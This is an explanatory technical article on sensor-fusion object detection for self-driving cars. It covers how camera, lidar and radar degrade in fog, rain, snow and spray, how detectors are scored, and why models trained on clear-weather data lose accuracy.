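# Why sensor-fusion perception models trained in clear weather fail in fog, rain and snow

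## What is sensor fusion, and what is clear-weather training?

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several kinds of sensor into one estimate of the surroundings. Self-driving cars and other robots use it so that one sensor can compensate for another's weaknesses. In most current systems, a neural network learns to do this from labelled recordings of drives, most of which took place in clear weather. Networks trained this way can lose much of their accuracy in fog, rain or snow, and sometimes do worse than a network that uses only one of the sensors.

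A camera records colour, edges and texture in a flat image, which helps distinguish a cyclist from a signpost but doesn't directly measure distance. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and produces a point cloud, which is a set of 3D positions on the surfaces that reflected the light. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and radial speed, the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. Each kind of data is called a *modality*. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes the cars used to collect one of the standard public driving datasets. Each carried six cameras, one lidar accurate to about 2 cm at up to 70 m, and five radars with a range of up to 250 m.

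Radar points are much sparser than lidar points, partly because of processing inside the sensor. A radar first produces a dense grid of reflected power, and a thresholding step then keeps only the strong peaks (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022, *K-Radar*). Ordinary car radar also gives no height, but the newer 4D radar measures elevation as well as range, horizontal angle and radial speed.

The main task is object detection. For each nearby road user, the network must output a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a 3D box. Seven numbers define the box: three for position, three for size and one for heading.

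### One car, from raw data to a box

A car 50 m ahead of a vehicle with the nuScenes sensors is about 40 pixels across in the front camera image, which is 1,600 pixels wide and spans 70 degrees. If a network judged distance from the car's width alone, a one-pixel error would change its estimate by more than a metre. The lidar returns sparse points from the surfaces that face it. Caesar and colleagues counted up to about 100 points on an object at 80 m, and as many as 12,000 at 3 m. The radars add perhaps ten returns at 50 m, with imprecise positions, but each return includes a speed.

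An image network turns the pixels into a feature map, a coarser grid whose cells hold learned numbers about shapes and textures. A second network sorts the lidar points into small cubes (voxels) or vertical columns (pillars) and computes features for each one. Radar returns go through a similar step. Calibration data, meaning the exact position and angle of each sensor on the vehicle, are used to match pixels and points that belong to the same place. The network combines the features, and its last part, the detection head, proposes boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Several boxes usually cover the same car, so a clean-up step keeps the one with the highest confidence and deletes those that overlap it.

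### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Fusion designs differ mainly in when they combine the modalities. Early fusion combines raw or nearly raw data. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) built a simple early-fusion baseline in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*. They projected the lidar and radar data onto the camera image, so that a pixel could hold colour, depth, height and laser intensity, and fed the combined data to a single network.

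In intermediate fusion, each sensor's data first passes through its own layers, and the network combines the resulting features partway through. It often combines them in a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down grid of the ground around the vehicle. Lidar and radar features come with positions, so the network can place them directly in the grid. Camera features lack positions, so the network typically estimates a depth for each part of the image and uses it to choose a grid square. An error in the depth estimate puts the camera's evidence for a car in the wrong square.

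The grid also grows quickly with range. With half-metre squares, covering 50 m in every direction takes 40,000 squares, and covering 400 m takes 2.56 million. In *TruckDrive*, Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues (2026) name this growth as one of the obstacles to long-range perception on highways. BEV is also poorly suited to early fusion. Bijelic and colleagues avoided it because the first layers of a top-down lidar network have little in common with those of an image network.

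In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and the system combines only their finished detections. In *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026) start with ready-made camera and lidar detectors. They match the detectors' candidates and convert each confidence score into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the detector gives that score when a pedestrian is present than when there is none. If the ratio is 8 for the camera and 0.5 for the lidar, and the two detectors err independently, the combined ratio is 4. The system accepts the pedestrian when 4 is greater than the prior odds against a pedestrian being present. Late fusion lets engineers reuse detectors without retraining them, but it discards low-level detail that the sensors could have shared. Venkatachalam and colleagues write that early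 and intermediate fusion are the most accurate on clear-weather benchmarks, but that their tight coupling is brittle once one sensor degrades.

Authors do not agree on these labels. Bijelic and colleagues call a network "late fusion" if it joins features just before the box prediction, which is intermediate fusion by the definitions above. Some methods fit no label well. *A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes PointPainting, which attaches the output of an image network to raw lidar points, so the fusion happens early in the lidar processing but rather late in the camera processing.

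### How detectors are scored

A predicted box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is high enough. IoU is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. KITTI, a German dataset from 2012 that is still a standard benchmark, requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians (*CenterNet3D*, 2020). If a predicted box has the right size and heading but sits 40 cm to one side of a car 1.8 m wide, its IoU is 1.4/2.2, or 0.64, so it is a miss on KITTI. The same box is a hit on K-Radar, the 4D radar dataset from Paek and colleagues, under the protocol used in *RAF* (2026), which requires only 0.5. This difference alone means that scores from the two datasets are not comparable.

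nuScenes drops overlap altogether and matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Caesar and colleagues made this choice because a small shift leaves a pedestrian's box with no overlap at all, which makes it hard to compare camera-only detectors with lidar ones.

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes, which tends to raise recall and lower precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale of 0 to 100.

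Suppose a scene contains five cars and a detector outputs six boxes. In order of decreasing confidence, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right, wrong and right, and the detector misses one car. Precision at the four correct boxes is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6. Each correct box adds a fifth to recall, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0)/5, or 68%. If fog hides the car matched by the correct box with the lowest confidence, AP falls to 55%. If fog instead adds one false box with the highest confidence, AP falls to about 50%. Missing a car and detecting one that isn't there are very different failures on the road, but a drop in AP doesn't show which occurred.

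Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over object classes and, on nuScenes, over the four distance thresholds. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) then adds the quality of the matched boxes:

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1, e_i)\bigr)\right]$$

The five errors $e_i$ are those in position (metres), size, heading (radians), velocity (metres per second) and attributes, such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. In this formula, mAP runs from 0 to 1. For example, two detectors that Caesar and colleagues tested had nearly the same mAP, 30.5% for PointPillars, which uses lidar, and 30.4% for MonoDIS, which uses a camera. But MonoDIS placed boxes less accurately, and its velocity error of 1.55 m/s exceeded the cap, so it earned no credit for velocity. Its NDS was 38.4%, compared with 45.3% for PointPillars.

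*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) notes that this benchmark's evaluation excludes labelled objects that have no lidar or radar return. In clear air, these are mostly hidden or distant objects. In a foggy test set, the same rule could remove some of the hardest cases without anyone noticing.

### Why training data are mostly clear

Clear-weather training means training a model only, or almost only, on data recorded without fog, rain or snow. It is common mainly because severe weather is rare. Bijelic and colleagues estimate that thick fog occurs in 0.01% of typical driving in North America. They cite only a study of the decline of fog in Europe for this, so the figure is best treated as a rough order of magnitude. At that rate, a 10,000 km drive would include one kilometre of thick fog, and the five and a half hours of driving in the nuScenes dataset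 would include two seconds.

Seeking out bad weather to record helps, up to a point. Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019. The drives yielded about 5,500 labelled frames in clear weather, 4,000 in snow or rain, 1,000 in light fog (visibility below 1 km) and 1,000 in dense fog (below 100 m). *Dual Radar* (2023), which presents a dataset with two kinds of 4D radar, acknowledges that its bad-weather recordings "did not meet expectations".

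Bad weather also makes data harder to label. Annotators usually draw 3D boxes around lidar points, but in bad weather those points may be missing. Paek and colleagues had to give their annotators a radar view for such cases.

The weather shares that Tu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *DriveDiTFit*, compiled for five well-known datasets show how little there is to learn from:

| Dataset | Sensors | Clear or cloudy (%) | Rain (%) | Snow (%) | Fog (%) |
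|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | camera, lidar | 100 | – | – | – |
| nuScenes | camera, lidar, radar | 78.1 | 21.9 | – | – |
| Waymo Open | camera, lidar | 99.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Zenseact Open | camera, lidar | 80.2 | 15.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| BDD100K | camera | 66.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 0.1 |

(The BDD100K row does not add up to 100 in the original.) nuScenes contains plenty of rain but no fog or snow, so the term "clear-weather training" only loosely fits a model trained on it. The rain is also fairly mild, at least by the standard of Bijelic and colleagues, who describe nuScenes and BDD100K as having light but not heavy bad weather.

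Newer datasets include more bad weather. K-Radar has 35,000 frames, including some in fog, rain, sleet and snow. MAN TruckScenes, recorded from a truck, has 747 scenes, some of them in fog, rain and snow, according to *Weakly Supervised Cross-Modal Learning for 4D Radar Scene Flow Estimation* (2026). TruckDrive has 165,000 labelled frames, 10% in fog and 10% in rain or other precipitation. That fog share is a thousand times the natural rate for thick fog, which suggests that the team sought fog out, counted much thinner fog, or both. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues, 2026) noted in June 2026 that TruckDrive had not yet released any data and that NVIDIA's fleet recordings lacked public labels. Those recordings total 1,727 hours from 25 countries, according to *CROWD* (2026), and probably contain more real weather than most of the other datasets.

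Severe-weather training data is available in 2026, but the amount is modest and varies by sensor. Two other 4D radar datasets, View-of-Delft (VoD) and TJ4DRadSet, contain no bad weather, according to *OmniHD-Scenes* (2024). *Fog-FWL* (2026), a lidar dataset made for fog, has 7,527 real frames, all recorded in artificial fog.

### Three training protocols

"Tested in fog" can describe quite different experiments, depending on what the model was trained on.

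Bijelic and colleagues trained only on the clear-weather part of their recordings and tested on the rest, with no geographic overlap between the two. This measures performance in kinds of weather that were absent from training.

**Mixed weather.** Paek and colleagues split K-Radar so that each weather condition is balanced across the training and test sets. *RAF* uses the same dataset, with 17,458 training and 17,536 test samples. A good score here shows how well a design performs in weather it has trained on, but is no evidence that it can handle weather missing from its training data.

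**Simulated weather.** *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) provides 666 simulated driving scenes, each in clear weather and at three fog densities, with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 m. Real recordings can't isolate the effect of fog this way because the light and traffic also change. The drawback of simulation is that its designers decide in advance how fog affects each sensor. FogDrive leaves the radar data unchanged because fog droplets are tiny compared with a radar wavelength. VoD-Fog also leaves it unchanged; *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) describes that dataset as VoD with simulated fog added only to the lidar. This assumption is reasonable for fog, but it means that any benefit from radar in such a test is partly a result of how the simulation was designed.

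Papers often blur these protocols, sometimes within a single results table. Bijelic and colleagues compare their clear-trained network with two domain-adaptation methods, which adjust a model to new conditions using samples of those conditions. The samples came from the bad-weather validation data, which the researchers call an unfair advantage. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) use a different protocol for each of two snow datasets. For one, they tested lidar detectors trained on clear KITTI data without further training. For the other, whose lidar has fewer beams, they first fine-tuned the detectors on half of the snowy recordings, after filtering out the falling flakes. They call the filtered data a "clean" baseline, but the filter leaves the snow lying on parked cars, so those detectors had in effect been trained on winter scenes.

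## What do fog, rain and snow do to each sensor?

Fog, rain and snow fill the air with particles of water or ice, which scatter light and radio waves. How much a particle scatters depends largely on its size relative to the wavelength. Fog droplets measure about 1 to 40 micrometres, according to Panwar and colleagues. The droplets are larger than the wavelength of visible light (about half a micrometre) or of most car lidars (0.9 micrometres), but at least a hundred times smaller than the 4 mm wavelength of car radar. Fog can therefore prevent a camera and a lidar from detecting objects while having almost no effect on radar.

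Bijelic and colleagues call this *asymmetric degradation*, meaning that weather degrades one sensor much more than another. Which sensor is worst affected depends on the type of weather, the light and even the state of the sensor's cover.

### Cameras in fog

Fog removes some of the light travelling from an object to the camera. It also scatters other light, from the sky or from headlamps, into the lens. The haze equation adds the two effects:

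$$I(d) = J\,e^{-bd} + L\,(1 - e^{-bd})$$

Here $J$ is the object's brightness in clear air, $d$ is its distance in metres, $L$ is the brightness of the fog (the *airlight*), and $b$ is the attenuation coefficient, which grows as the fog thickens. As $d$ increases, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches $L$, so distant objects take on the colour of the fog.

Airlight adds the same brightness to two surfaces at the same distance, $d$, so it doesn't change the difference between them. That difference equals the clear-air difference multiplied by $e^{-bd}$, so $e^{-bd}$ is the share of contrast that remains. Visibility, $V$, is the distance at which 5% of contrast remains, which gives $b = \ln(20)/V$, or about $3/V$. If visibility is 50 m, $b$ is about 0.06 per metre, and a camera keeps about 17% of the contrast of an object 30 m away.

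Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving*, checked this equation in a 30 m fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France. They moved three panels, reflecting 5%, 50% and 90% of the light, away from a camera. As the fog thickened, the bright panel got darker, the dark one brighter, and the middle one hardly changed, as the two terms predict. The equation also fitted the measured brightness well once the panels were fully inside the headlamp beams.

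It works less well at night with traffic, because the airlight is no longer the same everywhere. When the researchers added an oncoming car with its high beams on, the fog around the headlamps became a large glowing patch. Visibility was 50 to 60 m, better than in some of the tests without the car, yet the camera image showed nothing recognisable near the headlamps. So camera images of two scenes with the same measured visibility can contain very different amounts of information.

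### Lidar in fog

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the surviving share of its energy is $e^{-2bd}$. In the same fog, a pulse reflected from a car 30 m away keeps about 2.7% of its energy. The echo also weakens with the square of the distance, as it does in clear air. Together, the two losses make the car's echo as weak as that of the same car 180 m away on a clear day.

The weakness of the echo is only part of the problem. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, treat the fog as a second target. In simplified form, the power that returns from distance $d$ is

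$$P(d) \propto r(d)\,\frac{e^{-2bd}}{d^2}$$

where $r(d)$ is how strongly the matter at that distance reflects. In clear air, $r$ is zero until the pulse hits a solid surface. In fog, it has a small, constant value all the way to that surface. The droplets close to the sensor reflect little, but their echo has hardly weakened with distance, so it can be stronger than the echo from a real object. Hahner and colleagues show this happening with an object at 30 m. A lidar that reports only the strongest echo then records a point in the nearby fog, and the object disappears from the data.

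These false points gather in directions where a clear-weather scan would be nearly empty. In one real recording, the road had a hill on its left and open ground on its right. False points appeared only on the right, because the hill was close enough to return a stronger echo than the fog did.

Some lidars can also report the last echo of each pulse, which is more likely to come from a solid object. This reduces the clutter, but Hahner and colleagues still found many false points. If the object's echo is too weak to register, the last echo also comes from the fog.

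More laser power extends a lidar's range only slightly in fog. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) gives the clear-weather range of one 64-beam lidar as 120 m for a bright target and 50 m for a dark one. If the weakest detectable echo stays the same, the formula gives ranges of about 26 m and 17 m when visibility is 50 m. Doubling the laser's power would extend the range for the bright target from 120 to 170 m in clear air, but by less than 4 m in the fog.

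Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions*, report that lidars operating at 1,550 nanometres seem to do better in heavy fog than the usual 905-nanometre ones. Fog droplets scatter both wavelengths strongly, and the survey attributes the advantage to the higher power that the longer wavelength allows.

### Radar in fog, and the price of a long wavelength

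*Radars for Autonomous Driving* (Srivastav and Mandal, 2023) modelled how moderate and dense fog weaken the signals of a 77 GHz car radar and a 905-nanometre lidar. The fog greatly weakened the lidar signal but barely affected the radar signal.

The same long wavelength makes radar imprecise. The finest angle an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width, so a resolution of 1° requires an array about 23 cm wide, and 0.1° would require one 2.3 m wide. Srivastav and Mandal give 1° as typical of 4D radar and 0.1° horizontally for a 32-beam lidar. At 50 m, 0.1° spans 9 cm, but 1° spans 87 cm, so two pedestrians walking side by side can easily merge into one radar return.

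Surfaces that look rough in visible light can also act as mirrors for a 4 mm wave. This can cause multipath, where a signal bounces off a wall on its way to or from a car, arrives late and produces a ghost object in the wrong place. Weather doesn't cause either weakness, but the camera and lidar can correct for both in clear air and may not be able to in thick fog.

Radar's good reputation also rests on less research. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work on faults in all three sensors and found comparatively little on radar.

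### What the fog chambers measured

Natural fog changes quickly, so the most controlled measurements come from fog chambers. For their driving dataset, Bijelic and colleagues staged six street scenes in the Clermont-Ferrand chamber, with pedestrians, cyclists and an oncoming car in various combinations. They repeated the scenes in eight lighting conditions and at visibilities of about 30, 40 and 50 m. They recorded 35,000 frames, about an hour in total, and labelled 1,500 of them. They drew only 2D boxes on the camera images, because the lidar data were too poor for 3D boxes.

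They report that fog with visibility below 50 m cut lidar range to 25 m. But the chamber ended about 25 m from the sensors, so near 50 m visibility the test could not have shown a longer range even if the lidar had one. The earlier lidar benchmark gives firmer evidence, with a range well under 25 m when visibility was below 40 m. The formula above gives 22 m at 40 m visibility. These are best cases, because the target was a wet panel that reflected 90% of the light and faced the sensor squarely.

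That benchmark covered four lidars from two manufacturers, and three of them had the same range to within half a metre. Bijelic and colleagues also adjusted one model's laser power and noise threshold by hand, but this tuning and the use of several echoes together added only a few metres. On automatic settings, the lidars ran at an average power level of 5 out of 7. The researchers suspect that the bright echo from nearby fog led the control software to treat the laser as already strong enough.

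*Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues, 2023) tested a camera, a lidar and a radar together in an indoor hall in Ingolstadt, Germany. A white SUV drove towards the fixed sensors from 20 m away at 15 to 20 km/h. The team ran the test in dry air, in fog with a visibility of about 8 m, and in rain of 16 and 98 mm per hour, by day and in darkness. The fog was so extremely dense that, by the haze equation, less than 0.1% of contrast survives at 20 m.

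In dry conditions, the lidar recorded about 14,000 points on the ground. Rain reduced this to about 8,000 and fog to about 2,000. The radar detected the car in every condition, with the fewest points in heavy rain. It also returned slightly fewer points in fog than in dry air, possibly because water had collected on its cover, which can weaken the signal even if the droplets in the air do not.

Surprisingly, the average brightness of the lidar points and the overall contrast of the daytime camera images were both highest in fog. A ring of bright false points around the sensor raised the lidar average. The fog in that hall raised the camera contrast by spreading the pixel values over a wider range, although the images were less sharp. Contrast between the test panels in Clermont-Ferrand fell, as expected. A system that judges a sensor's health from whole-frame averages could therefore rate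 it as healthy just as it stops detecting objects.

### Rain

Raindrops are hundreds of times wider than typical fog droplets, but there are far fewer of them. The same amount of water blocks much less light in a few large drops than in many small ones, which is why drivers can see much further in heavy rain than in fog.

Rain weakens radar more than fog does because raindrops are close in size to radar's wavelength. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) models the echo with the same two-way exponential loss as for lidar in fog, in addition to radar's usual loss with the fourth power of distance. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) puts the loss at about 10 decibels per kilometre in heavy rain of 25 mm per hour. The signal travels 200 m to a car 100 m away and back,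 so the rain leaves 63% of the echo. A radar that could just detect an object at 100 m in dry air would detect it at about 90 m in this rain.

Zhang and colleagues put lidar's loss at about 35 decibels per kilometre, but that is for visibility below 500 m rather than a particular rate of rain, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Srivastav and Mandal modelled both sensors in rain and concluded that they perform well even when it is heavy.

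Rain also produces false radar returns. In the Ingolstadt tests, the radar detected raindrops as far as 5 m away in the lighter rain and 11 m away in the heavier rain. Simulations that leave radar data clean, a common shortcut, therefore overstate how well radar works in heavy rain. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) takes this shortcut in both rain and fog, adding simulated weather only to camera and lidar data, on the grounds that no validated model of radar degradation exists.

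For lidar, wet surfaces may matter more than drops in the air. In one set of measurements that Zhang and colleagues cite, raindrops in the beam barely reduced its power, but drops on the sensor's window reduced it by 25 to 50%. Puddles also deflect pulses away from the sensor, which removes points from the road surface. Water on a radar's cover can bend the beam, according to *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021).

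Artificial rain is harder to get right than artificial fog. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) reports that an outdoor test field at the same Ingolstadt centre, set to 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour, delivered about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm per hour. In a Japanese chamber, most lidars recorded the sprinkler water as vertical cylinders, which natural rain doesn't form. Test rain can also be far heavier than most drivers ever encounter. Zhang and colleagues note that more than 50 mm per hour is rare even in the tropics, and the heavier Ingolstadt setting was nearly double that. Dreissig and colleagues point out that heavier rain doesn't always produce a worse point cloud, so even an accurate rain rate is an imperfect guide to point-cloud quality.

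### Snow

Snowflakes are large enough to return lidar echoes and to hide the edges of objects in camera images. Traffic makes this worse by throwing up settled snow. Zhang and colleagues describe tests on snowy roads in Finland and Sweden in which a car carrying a lidar followed another car. The swirling snow left gaps in the point cloud ahead of and behind the test vehicle. They found similar gaps in a Canadian dataset with no car directly ahead, though flakes or meltwater on the lidar's window could also have caused those.

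Radar performs better, because ice affects radio waves less than liquid water does, so wet snow degrades radar more than dry snow. Zhang and colleagues estimate a loss of about 6 decibels per kilometre in snowfall of 10 mm per hour, which is heavy enough to cut visibility below 100 m.

Cold also affects lidar. One popular lidar has a minimum operating temperature of −10 °C, and Nordic and Canadian winters are often colder. Another test that Zhang and colleagues cite found that a temperature change from −20 °C to 60 °C delayed a lidar's timing by 6.8 nanoseconds, which shifts every distance by about a metre. This error is harder to notice than missing points because the point cloud still looks normal.

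### Road spray and dirty covers

Spray puts droplets in the air and water on the sensor itself. In *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), a car overtook a test vehicle on a wet surface and pulled in front of it. Once the car's spray engulfed the sensors, water stuck to them or to the windscreen and immediately blocked the view around the car. The radar tracked the car throughout. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* warns that spray can cause false radar detections, but the overtaking test was not a strong check of this because a large metal target was nearby and the radar was evaluated only qualitatively.

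Dirt on a sensor can impair it as much as fog does, even in clear weather. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which an even layer of dust on a laser scanner cut its maximum range by 75%. That would reduce the range of the 64-beam lidar above from 120 m to 30 m, about the same loss as in fog with a visibility of 65 m. A single drop on a camera lens can make the image useless, and slush on the lens can freeze into an opaque layer. Water on a radar's cover affects the sensor, but a layer of ice does not.

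Driving datasets probably understate the problem of snow and dirt covering sensors. Bijelic and colleagues filtered out frames with sensor failures, including covered sensors, before labelling their road recordings.

### Gated and thermal cameras

A gated camera fires a short laser pulse and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. In the Clermont-Ferrand camera test, the shutter opened 90 nanoseconds after the pulse, so the image began 13.5 m away and excluded laser light scattered by nearer fog. At 30 to 40 m visibility, the ordinary camera showed only highly reflective objects such as a construction sign, while the gated camera also showed mannequins at the far end of the chamber. The headlamps of an oncoming car barely affected the gated camera.

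It records no colour, though, its light still has to cross the fog twice, and eye-safety rules limit the laser's power. The chamber limited the test to about 25 m, so it provides little evidence about longer distances.

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm objects such as people and engines give off, so they need no light source. They tend to have low resolution. The thermal camera on Bijelic and colleagues' vehicle produced images of 640 by 480 pixels, compared with 1,920 by 1,024 for the ordinary cameras.

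### The asymmetry in one table

Researchers disagree about whether fog is worse for cameras or for lidar. Panwar and colleagues say it degrades the camera most, while Bijelic and colleagues stress the collapse in lidar range. The equations give a smaller loss for a camera in daylight, which keeps 17% of contrast at 30 m in a fog that leaves a lidar pulse 2.7% of its energy. But these percentages measure different things, and accuracy tests are needed to show how much contrast or pulse energy a detector needs. At night, the camera can easily do worse than the lidar.

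In their survey, Zhang and colleagues rated how much each condition affects each sensor, from 0 (negligible effect) to 5 (false or failed detection). A 3 means errors up to 30% of the time, and a 4 means 30 to 50%. The ratings are their judgements rather than measurements, so small differences mean little. The largest gaps between sensors are in strong light, where radar scores 0 and the camera 5, and in fog, where radar scores 0 and the camera and lidar both score 4.

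| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Gated camera | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain (under 4 mm/h) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Heavy rain (over 25 mm/h) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Fog (visibility under 500 m) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dense mist or smoke (under 100 m) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Snow | 2 falling, 3 lying | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dirt on the cover | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Strong light | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

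## How much accuracy is lost in bad weather?

In dense fog, some detectors have lost more than half of their clear-weather accuracy and others almost none. Detectors that rely on lidar usually lose the most, as the physics suggests. Rain and snow tend to reduce accuracy much less than fog does. The results for cameras conflict. One camera detector kept its full score in real fog, while another lost about 60% in simulated fog.

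Some of this disagreement comes from the tests themselves. A drop in AP measures the effect of weather only if the roads, traffic, sensors and labelling rules stay the same, which is hard to arrange outdoors.

### Real fog and snow in northern Europe

Bijelic and colleagues ran the first large test in real fog and snow. They used the same vehicle, sensors and clear-weather training data for every detector, but the roads and traffic differed between weather conditions. The detectors had to find cars and draw a 2D box around each one in the camera image. The researchers used KITTI's three difficulty levels. The easy level includes cars that are large in the image and unobstructed, while the hard level also includes small and largely hidden ones.

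Most of the detectors use SSD, a simple design that predicts all its bounding boxes in a single pass. Four versions used one sensor each, and two fused all four sensors. Concat SSD combines the data at the start, and Fusion SSD combines features just before the box prediction. The researchers also trained two published lidar-camera detectors. AVOD-FPN combines camera and lidar features for each candidate box. Frustum PointNet finds a car in the image and then uses lidar points to locate it in space.

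These are the AP scores for easy cars:

| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 85.43 | 87.76 | 87.89 | 84.33 |
| Gated camera only | 77.10 | 80.65 | 75.16 | 77.32 |
| Lidar only | 73.46 | 68.43 | 28.98 | 67.50 |
| Radar only | 10.26 | 16.92 | 16.33 | 12.94 |
| AVOD-FPN | 66.47 | 60.40 | 33.95 | 59.55 |
| Frustum PointNet | 80.06 | 84.06 | 76.69 | 78.34 |
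| Concat SSD | 86.12 | 87.98 | 77.99 | 83.63 |
| Fusion SSD | 87.73 | 88.33 | 74.07 | 85.49 |

The lidar detector lost 44 points between clear weather and dense fog, and AVOD-FPN lost 33. (The paper's text gives a lidar drop of 45.38 points, but its table gives 44.48.) Concat SSD and Fusion SSD slightly outperformed the camera detector in clear weather but fell about 10 and 14 points behind it in dense fog, because the redundancies they had learned in clear air no longer held. The paper's design, which weights each sensor by how much information its data contain, lost only 2 points.

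Light fog, with visibility between 100 m and 1 km, lowered the lidar detector's accuracy by only 5 points. The range formula for lidar in fog also predicts that most of the loss occurs at short visibility. The 64-beam lidar can detect a bright target at 120 m in clear air. It would detect the same target at about 91 m when visibility is 1 km, but only at 38 m when visibility is 100 m.

In snow and rain, which the researchers grouped together, the lidar detector lost 6 points and Fusion SSD lost 2. The lidar detector's loss was a little larger for cars in the hard category, where its score fell from 54.62 to 46.83. These figures exclude frames in which snow or dirt covered a sensor.

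The radar-only score rose from 10.26 to 16.33 in dense fog. Fog can't improve a radar, so something besides the weather must have changed. Bijelic and colleagues attribute the gain to simpler scenes. Traffic may be lighter in bad weather, for example, and drivers may leave larger gaps, so fewer cars hide one another. The object counts in their supplement support this, with about four cars per labelled frame across the dataset but fewer than two in dense fog. The true lidar loss is therefore probably larger than the table suggests, and easier scenes may have hidden a loss for the camera.

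### The same scenes in different weather

In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to change the weather while keeping the scenes the same. Their detectors are cooperative, so up to five nearby vehicles share what their sensors pick up and each can detect objects hidden from its own view. They trained every detector only on clear-weather data, then tested it on a second set of scenarios, each repeated in clear air, in rain at 12 and at 40 mm per hour, in fog, and in fog with rain.

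The table shows AP at an IoU of 0.5. In each cell, the first number is for sparse traffic and the second for dense traffic.

| Weather | Lidar-camera | Lidar only | Radar-camera | Lidar-radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 67.37 / 61.97 | 69.54 / 69.15 | 60.64 / 47.18 | 72.51 / 70.38 |
| Soft rain | 64.39 / 59.14 | 65.47 / 63.31 | 60.12 / 46.33 | 71.63 / 67.00 |
| Heavy rain | 65.27 / 61.06 | 63.51 / 61.54 | 59.11 / 46.49 | 72.23 / 64.97 |
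| Fog | 32.97 / 34.32 | 36.00 / 35.77 | 60.84 / 45.55 | 63.07 / 53.11 |
| Fog and rain | 28.05 / 29.10 | 33.60 / 31.34 | 59.72 / 46.01 | 60.50 / 51.61 |

In sparse traffic, the lidar-camera detector's score fell by 2 points in heavy rain and 34 in fog. The camera didn't prevent the loss in fog, where the detector scored slightly lower than the lidar-only one, though the two have different designs.

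The lidar-camera detector did slightly better in heavy rain than in soft rain. This may be chance, since the differences are below two points and the lidar-only detector shows no such reversal. However, *A Quantitative Analysis of Point Clouds from Automotive Lidars* (2021) reports similar reversals in artificial rain.

The radar-camera detector scored near 60 in every condition, but only because the team did not degrade the radar data. This probably makes the rain scores too high. The fog score is more plausible, but we can learn little from it about the camera. CARLA adds fog to camera images, yet the detector scored the same in fog as in clear air. The comparison includes no camera-only detector, so we can't tell whether the radar-camera detector relied mostly on radar or the simulated fog barely affected the camera.

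Even though fog did not affect its radar data, the lidar-radar detector lost 9 points in sparse traffic and 17 in dense traffic. So having one unaffected sensor greatly reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it.

The study also shows why the clear-weather baseline has to come from the same scenarios as the fog score. The lidar-camera detector scored 83.65 on clear test scenes from its training dataset, but 67.37 on the new, more complex scenarios in equally clear weather. The change of dataset alone lowered its score by 16 points. Comparing the fog score with 83.65 would have put the loss from fog at 51 points instead of 34.

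### A truck dataset in which fog raised the score

Yazgan and colleagues also used real recordings from the truck dataset MAN TruckScenes. They trained versions of the PointPillars detector on clear scenes and tested them on foggy ones, scoring only car detections. The lidar-only version scored 17.70 in clear or overcast weather and 25.82 in fog.

The researchers attribute the increase to the choice of scenes. All the foggy scenes were on highways, while the rest of the data also covered city, residential and rural roads. Highways have fewer cars to detect, and fewer of them are hidden behind other objects. The labels may also have contributed because, as on nuScenes, the test leaves out cars with no lidar or radar return.

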